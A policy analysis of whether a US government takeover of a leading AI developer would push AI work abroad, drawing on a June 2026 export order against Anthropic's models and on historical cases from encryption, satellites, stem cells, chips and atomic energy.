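Chinese models had made their largest gains before the order. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) calculates that their share rose from 15% to 52% in the year to mid-April. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most-used models in the week before its 16 June article were all Chinese. According to Quartz (2026), American companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. An OpenRouter analyst attributed this to price, as open Chinese models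 cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones.

The figures that could suggest a jump after the order may not be comparable. Quartz, writing on 7 July, gave the weekly peak for American companies as 46%, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported about 60% later that month, when Fable was already back. eWeek also cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of July, which would be hard to reconcile with a 46% peak unless the sources were counting differently.

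Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter kept rising long after Fable returned. In late February, they accounted for 61% of the tokens going to the platform's ten most-used models, according to Dataconomy. That figure was about 72% in mid-September, according to the weekly totals in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), and about 87% in OpenRouter's November rankings. One cheap DeepSeek model accounted for much of the later increase. The 18-day order in June is a poor explanation for a rise that began a year earlier and was still continuing five months later.

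OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. It does not record what customers buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and it counts tokens instead of money. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens in August but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Fortune, 2026) gives a broader view, using the payment company Ramp's records of its business customers' purchases. Among those that paid for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, though Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

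WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that many of the American companies that switched use hosting companies that keep their data in the United States. Switching this way sends no data and little money to China, so it does little to speed up Chinese developers.

### New projects and old plans

Much of Europe's apparent response to the order was already under way. The European Commission had published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. Under the package, the Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and foresees €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. It had not settled where the money would come from. Nolan quotes the economist Cristina Caffarra, who leads a campaign for European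 technology, calling the package "very feeble".

France and Germany were also about to set up a joint AI centre, with offices opening in July and work starting by the end of the year. A week after the order, the German partner told Kaufmann (2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*) that the two countries had already agreed on the first steps. By 16 June, Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, so the order is unlikely to have prompted those talks. The order did not create such plans, though it may have made them easier to fund.

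By early December there was no public sign that the order had caused a large foreign contract, a new training project or a group of resignations. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter than before, but it still grew, which would be surprising if many customers had left for good.

The most visible lasting effect was in Washington. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through the interdepartmental review that licence applications get. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate before release. That threat may help explain why the voluntary review had in effect become compulsory by December.

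### A brief suspension and a permanent takeover

Fable had been on sale for three days when it went offline, so few customers had built anything important on it. This was one reason the research firm Forrester expected limited losses, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. Customers could also switch immediately to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI's. Nationalising every leading American developer would leave customers with no private American frontier model to switch to.

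Foreign customers also had reason to expect the interruption to end. During the negotiations, officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns (Fortune, 2026). A company would not normally rebuild its software for an interruption of a few weeks, and a government could not build a rival laboratory in that time. A takeover with no end date would give both more reason and more time to act.

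The order is even weaker evidence about whether nationalisation would make staff leave. It did not change who employed Anthropic's staff, put them on civil service salaries or make their shares worthless. The company's foreign researchers lost permission to use its newest models, but they regained access to Mythos after two weeks. A permanent rule that kept them away from the company's main work would be a much stronger reason to leave.

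The June episode, however, could overstate how many customers a takeover would drive away. The order stopped all sales of the two models, whereas a state-owned developer would probably want to keep its foreign customers, if only for the revenue.

The order did show that the US government can cut foreigners off from an American model without owning the company. A letter was enough, and Anthropic complied the same evening. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first. A French company that fears losing access has reason to worry about every American developer, private or state-owned. Much of the risk already exists, so losing foreign customers is a weaker argument against nationalisation in particular. A takeover would drive away only customers who trusted a private American company but not a state-owned one.

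Supply guarantees could reassure some customers, but only if the government accepted limits on when it could interrupt service. A promise from the developer would not be enough, since Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers in June and could not. Without such limits, customers can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier ready, as Siemens and ChapsVision already did. That makes a later switch easier, even if they buy just as much from American companies until then.

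Allied governments will take longer to respond. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage at first but encourage allies to depend on it less over time. Even a government that decided in June 2026 to train its own frontier model would have made little visible progress by December, because large data centres take so long to build.

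## Have past restrictions pushed technologies abroad?

The June order ended before foreign companies or governments could build much in response. Four other American restrictions lasted long enough to measure their results: limits on exporting encryption, arms-export rules for satellites, a limit on federal money for stem-cell research, and controls on advanced chips. The companies and universities affected kept their owners and managers but lost some customers or funding, so these cases can show how readily foreigners fill the gap left by a restriction, but not how well a laboratory works once the state runs it.

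### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. Each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Until 1996 the US government classed encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains. The Clinton administration then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, and companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted plans for key recovery, which lets the authorities obtain the key. There are about 65,000 times as many possible 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, but in 1998 campaigners built a machine that cracked a 56-bit key in less than three days.

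Opponents of the limits said that foreign companies were taking the business. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than a December 1997 survey had found. At least 167 used strong methods with keys longer than 56 bits. The foreign products were about as good as American ones on average, and some foreign companies advertised that buying American meant red tape and weak encryption.

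The German company Brokat benefited most clearly from the limits. A report by a presidential advisory committee, which Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, said Brokat offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers. Within four years it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the limits also cost American companies sales of other software.

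These examples show that some customers switched, but the count does not show how many foreign products existed because of the limits. The internet was growing quickly and would have created demand for encryption anyway. Some of the increase came from better searching. For example, Mexico's total rose from one to six because the researchers discovered five products from one company. They did not update the American list, although they expected it had grown too. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the limits, paid for part of the work. Hoffman and colleagues did not identify the cause of the growth and suggested that economists combine their data with other measures to find it.

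The government simplified the rules for exporting encryption in January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit products for review before selling them, and the government could still examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. If the old limits had been the main reason the foreign industry existed, its share of products should have fallen after the rules changed.

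The foreign share of encryption products seems to have risen since 1997. A survey that year listed 656 foreign products out of 1,619, or 41%. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 546 out of 865, or 63%. The two surveys are hard to compare, because the later one relied heavily on tips from readers of Schneier's blog and included many free programs. It listed only six products from China, which is surely far too few, and Schneier and colleagues call their totals lower bounds. Still, there is no sign in these figures that foreign encryption depended on American export limits.

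A more likely reason for its growth is that encryption was easy to develop. Researchers published the best methods, and a small team could turn them into a product. European cryptographers designed the two encryption standards that the US government had most recently adopted. Some projects could also move easily between countries. Silent Circle, which sold secure communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014, and volunteers in France, Germany and Tanzania separately continued work on the encryption program TrueCrypt after its anonymous developers abandoned it.

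Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey proved that the limits had not made encryption less available abroad and had put American companies at a disadvantage. The survey does show that foreigners could easily buy strong encryption, which defeated much of the limits' purpose. The disadvantage was real but apparently did not last. Brokat became insolvent in 2001 after the dot-com crash, and in 2016 the United States still made more encryption products than any other country, and its products included the most widely used ones.

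### The request to pause code-breaking research

In December 2026 the US government again had to consider whether it could keep knowledge about encryption at home, this time knowledge of how to break it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the main encryption systems, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China would steal the results. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

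On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing such accounts.

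The day after the Times report, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure, so that people can repair their systems before attackers learn of a weakness, but says nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

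In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) cited Goldwasser and added that "American labs are not the only research labs." The two companies announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings, would not publish their methods and would move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

The statement also partly supports Goldwasser's view, because the two companies had found weaknesses separately within a few months. A third laboratory with equally good models would probably find them too. But few laboratories have such models, whereas dozens of small companies could write encryption software in the 1990s. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, as jhallard estimated early in 2026, they might make the same discoveries around July 2027. A pause by American companies would delay that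 date only by leaving less for spies to steal, and defenders would learn of further weaknesses later.

This request is the encryption measure most like nationalisation. The export limits restricted what companies could sell, but the agency reportedly wanted a say in what they studied and who did the work. VandeHei writes that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

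### Satellites

Congress moved commercial satellites to the State Department's list of munitions after investigators concluded that two American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets by advising Chinese engineers after failed launches of American-built satellites. From March 1999, the arms-export rules known as ITAR covered communications satellites and their parts. A European manufacturer that used even one American component on the list needed American permission to export the finished satellite, and could not get that permission for a launch from China.

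That gave European companies a reason to avoid American parts altogether. The French-Italian manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space began to offer satellites it described as "ITAR-free", and a Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. By a widely quoted industry estimate, American companies' share of the market for commercial communications satellites fell from an average of 83% before 1999 to about 50% afterwards.

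The new rules were probably only part of the reason. The collapse of telecommunications stocks in 2000 cut orders for new satellites. Customers often bought only about 20 large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could change market shares considerably. European manufacturers had also merged into larger companies and had decades of experience, some of it the result of earlier American restrictions. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch a Franco-German satellite only if its owners did not use it commercially, which strengthened the case for Europe's own Ariane rocket. France had already made a similar push for its own computers when Washington refused to sell it a supercomputer.

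A government survey found much smaller losses than the fall in market share suggests. In the survey, which the Commerce Department published in 2014, American space companies estimated that they had lost $1 billion to $2 billion in sales in total to export controls between 2009 and 2012. Manufacturers worldwide were then selling more than $10 billion of satellites a year, so the losses came to less than 5% of the market. The companies may have exaggerated their losses to get the rules changed, or underestimated them by leaving out customers who never asked them for an offer.

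Doing without American parts was also harder than the advertising implied. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges of exporting parts without a licence. Some of those parts had gone into satellites sold as ITAR-free. Thales Alenia Space then stopped selling satellites under that description.

Congress let the president relax the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's more lenient list in 2014. The ban on exports to China remained. The United States has since regained its dominance, but mainly because SpaceX launches satellites cheaply and has built thousands of its own for its Starlink internet service. Judging by the satellite industry, a restriction can reduce a country's market share for a decade or more without permanently ending its lead, provided its companies are still free to try something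 new.

### Stem cells

The limit on stem-cell funding is a closer parallel to the argument about AI researchers, because it restricted research at home rather than sales abroad. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998, using money from a biotechnology company because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos.

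On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on stem-cell lines, cultures that keep renewing themselves, but only for lines that already existed. These were the first federal grants for this research, but scientists had hoped for more. They could still use private or state money to work on new lines. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, making those lines poorly suited to treating patients. A laboratory that also worked on new lines had to keep that work physically separate from its federally funded research.

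Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect of Bush's policy by counting the later American and foreign papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes, to allow for the general tendency of science to spread to other countries. American scientists had also pioneered RNA interference, in 1998, but Bush's policy did not affect it.

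American research that built on the stem-cell papers was 35–40% below the expected level. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 but averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 American output was statistically indistinguishable from foreign output. These percentages measure American output relative to foreign output, so they would grow if Americans published less or if foreigners published more. They therefore do not show the displacement rate, which is the foreign gain divided by the domestic loss.

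The recovery came mostly from researchers who worked around the policy. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors for it by 2006. American scientists could also contribute to work in countries with looser rules without moving there. The number of papers they wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but showed no further effect from the policy.

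A later study disputes that the overall loss was large. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Americans contributed 34%, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and more than their 29% share of other stem-cell research since 1999. The table compares these shares with those of countries that had flexible rules on human embryonic stem-cell research, such as Britain, Israel and China, and countries that restricted it, such as Germany, France and Japan.

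| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Countries with flexible rules did unusually well in this field, but apparently at the expense of countries like Germany and Japan, where the law or strong public disapproval limited the research itself, whatever the source of the money. American scientists could apply elsewhere for funding, including to state governments, which provided $250 million in 2007 alone. Much of the movement was within the United States, where output rose in the states that had begun funding the research in 2005 or 2006 and fell in those that never did.

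The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, since both found an early lag that later shrank. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so a total that runs to 2010 consists mainly of papers from the recovery. Furman and colleagues looked more closely at the early years, but only at research that cited 16 papers, so they would have missed entirely new approaches. Vakili and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that the United States did lose ground in creating new cell lines. The policy targeted this work, which made up less than a tenth of the field.

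Few scientists seem to have emigrated because of the policy. The best known to leave was Roger Pedersen, who moved from the University of California to Cambridge, but he announced the move several weeks before Bush's decision. However, in interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite, scientists and others in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave them a chance to make their mark.

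### Advanced chips

The controls on AI chips differ from the other three restrictions because they are meant to hold a rival back. In October 2022 the US government began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the essential equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer, and in December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200.

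The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI. China has added only about a seventh as much computing power as the United States since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimates, and smugglers supplied much of it. Chinese buyers would not pay smugglers if they could easily get equally good chips at home. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

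But Chinese companies would have had less computing power even without the controls, because they earn too little from AI to match American spending. A lag of about seven months is also small for a country with so much less computing power. Chinese developers seem to make up much of the difference by using chips more efficiently and learning from American models.

DeepSeek's success, usually cited as evidence that the controls failed, shows what a skilled team could do under the first, looser version of them. In December 2024 the company released V3, a model that rivalled the best American ones of a few months earlier, and said the final training run had used only 2,048 chips. These were Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 is weaker evidence about the later controls, whose effects take longer to appear because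 companies keep using the chips they already have.

The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers they had struggled to win. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with better software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to nothing. He had an interest in blaming the controls, and Beijing caused some of the fall by telling companies not to buy the chips that Washington still allowed. Even so, much of the demand went to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

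It is harder to tell how much the 2022 controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking. The state had already set up large investment funds for the industry in 2014 and 2019, though the third fund, in 2024, was about two-thirds larger than the second. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone whose main chip was made in China and was more advanced than they had expected. But some of Huawei's apparent progress in AI chips depended on more than two million central components that intermediaries had obtained from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that was not supposed to supply Huawei.

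The most useful measure is how much computing power the Chinese industry can supply, and Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's. The controls therefore seem to have both slowed Chinese AI and encouraged Chinese chipmaking, but Chinese production has so far replaced only a small part of what the controls keep out. This could change within a decade if Chinese companies learn to make the equipment they can no longer buy.

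Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the US government blocked sales of its H20 chip to China, but its total sales kept growing because American companies wanted more chips than it could deliver. In a weaker market, the lost Chinese sales might have reduced its research budget.

### What made displacement large or small

| Restriction | Foreign ability at the start | Cost of entry | Main period | Foreign gain |
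|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Strong in many countries | Low | To 2000 | Many products and some valuable niches |
| Satellite exports | Strong in Europe | High | 1999–2014 | Lasting orders, but the share due to the rules is disputed |
| Stem-cell funding | Strong in a few countries | Moderate | 2001–2009 | A relative gain that had mostly faded by 2007 |
| Chip exports to China | Weak for the best chips | Very high | Since 2022 | A protected market, but little production so far |

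Foreign competitors gained most quickly where they could already make the restricted product. High development costs keep out newcomers but offer little protection against competitors that have already made the investment. Satellites cost far more to develop than encryption software, yet European companies won orders within a few years because they had factories and experienced engineers. China had plenty of money and customers for AI chips but could not make enough of them.

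In AI, China is the competitor that has already made most of that investment. Its developers train strong models and could take on customers who left an American company, as far as their chips allowed. Most other countries have some talented people but lack the equipment, like a government that wanted to make advanced chips in 2022. If the US government took over a leading developer, the foreign gains would therefore probably go mainly to existing Chinese developers and to the few other places, such as the Gulf states, that are already building large data centres.

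The stem-cell case also shows that alternatives at home matter. American scientists who lost federal money could turn to donors, companies and state governments, while their German colleagues had no such legal option. Nationalising one AI developer would resemble Bush's policy in leaving researchers with alternatives, while a single national project would resemble the German restrictions in removing them.

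A longer restriction gives foreign companies more time to design new products and win customers' trust, but it also gives people at home more time to adapt. American stem-cell research was recovering years before President Obama lifted the funding limit in 2009. The loss came early, when foreign laboratories could carry on as before and Americans had not yet found other money. If AI followed the same course, most of the damage from a takeover would come in the first two or three years, which is longer than the American lead of only a few months.

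## What did the American state monopoly on atomic energy do?

The US government took over the field of atomic energy, going further than restricting sales or funding. It paid for nearly all the work from 1942, and from 1946 to 1954 the law barred anyone else from owning the essential materials and plants. Baig and Annett treat this as a precedent for AI, while Cowen doubts that it applies.

### An industry built from nothing

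Britain had the first serious plan for an atomic bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who had fled the Nazis, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms, not tons, of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. A British committee confirmed in 1941 that such a bomb was practical and sent its report to Washington. The US Army took charge of the American work in 1942 and that September gave command of the Manhattan Project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon.

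The government owned the plants, but Groves hired companies and universities to run most of them. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran the main uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. DuPont, which critics had accused of profiteering in the First World War, accepted a fee of one dollar on top of its costs and gave up any patents.

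DuPont's engineers also improved on the physicists' plans. The physicists wanted about 1,500 fuel channels in the first Hanford reactor, and DuPont added some 500 more as a precaution. The reactor started in September 1944 but soon stopped, because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. Loading fuel into the spare channels solved the problem.

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars, according to the historian Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). About 80% of that paid for plants to make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, and only 4% paid for Los Alamos. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". At its peak the project took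 0.4% of the country's economic output, according to a congressional study summarised in Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*.

The contractors employed 125,310 people in June 1944, the busiest month. Because so many workers left, about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Hanford's construction sites lost a fifth of their workers in an average month, with three resignations for every dismissal. Of those who resigned, 13% blamed poor working conditions and only 2% complained about pay. The project could withstand these losses because most workers did construction that others could quickly take over.

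Los Alamos had a couple of thousand staff at most, and its physicists were hard to replace. The army wanted to make them officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists Oppenheimer was eager to recruit, objected to military command, and Bacher joined only on condition that he could resign the day the army took over the laboratory. The army never did, and the scientists remained civilian employees under the University of California's contract. Even in wartime, the government gave up some control to get the researchers it needed.

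Those researchers had few other places to go. Many were refugees, and many feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up the attempt, and he abandoned weapons work. Groves's scientists tested a bomb 34 months after he took command, in July 1945.

The army had no atomic industry to take over. Scientists discovered only at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and the metal's main commercial uses were in colouring glass and pottery. No company would have built plants on the scale of Hanford for a product with no buyers. Groves therefore had no shareholders to compensate, customers to keep or established team to upset. The closest case to a takeover was in Canada, where the government expropriated Eldorado, a uranium mining and refining company, in 1944. Eldorado kept supplying the project, but its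 main asset was a mine, which could not be moved abroad.

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a government can create an industry quickly when it pays companies to do much of the work, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens to an existing company after the government seizes it.

### The law of 1946

The Manhattan Project's workforce shrank while Congress argued about who should control atomic energy after the war. More than 10,000 people left in September 1945, and staff numbers kept falling until late 1946. Wellerstein attributes the decline partly to uncertainty and congressional delay. Some departures were inevitable once the war ended, but many leading scientists also returned to their universities without waiting to learn who their next employer would be. A long political argument over nationalising an AI developer could likewise lead staff to leave before any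 takeover.

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissile material in the country. Only the Commission could own plants that could make such material, apart from research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Reactors that run on ordinary uranium produce plutonium, and the Act allowed no commercial licences for equipment that produced it. In practice, this ruled out private nuclear power stations.

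The Act also created a category of information called restricted data, which included everything about making weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the Commission cleared it for release. Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The FBI had to investigate people before they could work with the data. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for weapons or fissile material, and they had to report such inventions to the Commission.

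One clause made it illegal for anyone to take part "directly or indirectly" in producing fissile material outside the United States, so an American company could not escape the monopoly by building a plant in Canada.

The Act was severe, but it took little from private owners because the army already owned nearly all the important plants. It promised "just compensation" for any fissile material or patents that people held. The army's plants passed to the Commission, and contractors went on running them. DuPont had never wanted to stay, and General Electric replaced it at Hanford in September 1946. The country mainly lost the work of an unknown number of companies that might have entered the field without the monopoly.

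### Britain's bomb

British scientists joined the Manhattan Project after Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 to combine their countries' work. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue the partnership after the war, but Roosevelt died the following April and few people in Congress knew of the agreement. In April 1946 President Truman refused to help Britain build plants of its own. The Act then stopped the exchange of information on industrial uses and made it a crime to disclose restricted data for the benefit of any foreign country, including allies.

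By the end of 1945 Clement Attlee's government in Britain had already decided to set up a research centre at Harwell and to build a reactor for making plutonium. The American refusals seem to have strengthened its resolve to build a bomb. In October 1946 two ministers objected to the cost of a uranium plant. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, reportedly replied that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on it, so that no American secretary of state could talk to his successors as one had just talked to him. A committee of six ministers approved the bomb in January 1947, and Britain tested it off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

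Britain had most of the ability to build a bomb before the Act. About two dozen members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb. They could reconstruct much of the American plutonium bomb from memory and notes. They knew less about producing plutonium because the Americans had kept them out of Hanford. British engineers relied on research at an Anglo-Canadian laboratory and worked out the rest themselves.

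Being excluded thus gave British ministers another reason to pay for an independent programme, but it also made that programme slower and more expensive. With American help, Britain would probably have had a bomb sooner but a smaller industry of its own. In late 1949 officials from the two countries discussed concentrating production in the United States and giving Britain some American-made bombs. The talks collapsed in February 1950 after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a member of the wartime British mission who had spied for Moscow. When Congress allowed close cooperation again in 1958, Britain adopted American warhead designs, and it later bought American missiles.

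Congress could have imposed the same exclusion without state ownership by applying the secrecy rules to private companies, just as the Commerce Department barred foreigners from a private company's models in June 2026. Britain's separate programme is therefore evidence of how allies respond when the United States denies them access, and only indirectly evidence about state ownership.

### The Soviet bomb

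The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years before most American officials expected. Groves had thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years, partly because he believed they had little good uranium ore. A CIA estimate from July 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

Spies gave the Soviet Union the design for the atomic bomb it tested in 1949. Fuchs and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, each described the American plutonium bomb to Soviet agents in 1945, and the Soviet device was a close copy. Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail at Los Alamos, but they caught no spies there (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). If advocates of a takeover expect the government to guard AI secrets better than a company would, they have to explain why it would do better than it did in 1945.

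Espionage is usually thought to have saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. It could not have saved much more, because the hardest part was making fissile material. Soviet agents had stolen information about the American plants, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, purify it and build reactors. It started its first plutonium production reactor only in June 1948, with uranium captured in Germany or mined mostly in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet effort employed about 600,000 people, somewhat more than the American one had by the end of the war.

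Soviet physicists could also have built a bomb without the stolen design. Two of them had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and Stalin had approved a small atomic programme by early 1943. In 1951 Soviet physicists tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and considerably more powerful than their copy of the stolen one.

The American policy of excluding other countries from its atomic work had almost no effect on the Soviet programme, because the United States had never shared that work with Moscow. Stalin put the programme on an emergency footing two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. He would have had the same reason to do so if DuPont, rather than the government, had owned the Hanford plutonium plant.

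Under the state monopoly, the American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to more than a thousand in 1953. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb. Its lead in atomic bombs had been four years. This record is some evidence against the claim that a state-owned programme must fall behind, but the Soviet programme was also state-owned, so the comparison cannot show whether private companies would have moved faster.

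### Why Congress let companies in

Civilian nuclear power made much slower progress. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, write that the United States devoted virtually all its atomic resources to defence between 1946 and 1952. Uranium was too scarce to spare for civilian power reactors. In December 1951 a small experimental reactor in Idaho became the first to generate useful electricity, but two years later the government had not begun to build a nuclear power station.

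Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, warned in October 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. He complained that when he warned of falling behind, too many people answered, "So what?" He thought that countries short of energy would drift towards Moscow if the Soviet Union won. He also worried about the uranium the United States bought abroad. According to Time magazine's report of his speech, Belgium and South Africa were demanding to know how to build power reactors in return for their ore.

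Officials took the danger more seriously than the public did. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that Congress changed the law in 1954 mostly to preserve American leadership and prestige and to show that atomic energy had peaceful benefits. Forecasts at the time showed no urgent need for the electricity. Holl and colleagues write that President Eisenhower regarded American nuclear knowledge as one of the country's "wasting assets", since other nations would eventually acquire it. He wanted to use it for diplomatic and commercial advantage while it was still scarce.

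But fear of foreign progress explains the hurry better than the choice of private ownership. Republicans wanted companies to own reactors. Many Democrats replied that only a strong government programme could keep the country ahead, and accused the Republicans of giving away technology that taxpayers had paid for. The argument grew out of an older quarrel over public and private electricity, and led to one of the longest Senate filibusters up to that time. Eisenhower also wanted to limit federal spending. When he signed the new Act on 30 August 1954, his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* emphasised cooperation with allies, the resources of private industry and relief for the taxpayer, and did not mention a race.

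Secrecy held back American companies as well as foreigners. Company representatives told Congress in 1953 that they could make progress only if it relaxed the limits on information, according to Walker and Wellock. A nationalised AI developer that hid its research from foreign rivals would probably hide it from other American companies too.

The 1954 Act let companies own reactors under licence, gave them access to much of the restricted data and allowed exchanges with other countries. Nuclear fuel had to remain government property until August 1964, when President Johnson signed a bill permitting private ownership (*Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*).

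Companies hesitated to build reactors because nuclear electricity would cost far more than electricity from coal, and an accident could ruin the owner. In January 1955 the Commission offered free research in its laboratories, subsidies and seven years without charges for the use of fuel. It received four proposals, two of which, according to Holl and colleagues, amounted to government projects with some private participation. By spring 1956, 58 companies had promised an estimated $358 million for reactors, according to Time's *ATOMIC POWER*, but Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee still said that the country was losing the race. That year he and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the government build six pilot plants, but Congress narrowly rejected the idea. In 1957 Congress limited companies' liability for nuclear accidents, because few would build reactors without such protection.

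### The first power stations

| Power station | First supplied the grid | Approximate electrical output | Main purpose | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obninsk, Soviet Union | June 1954 | 5 MW | Demonstration and research | State |
| Calder Hall, Britain | August 1956 | 50 MW per reactor | Plutonium for weapons, with electricity as a by-product | State |
| Shippingport, United States | December 1957 | 60 MW | Demonstration of civil power | State (reactor) and Duquesne Light (generating plant) |

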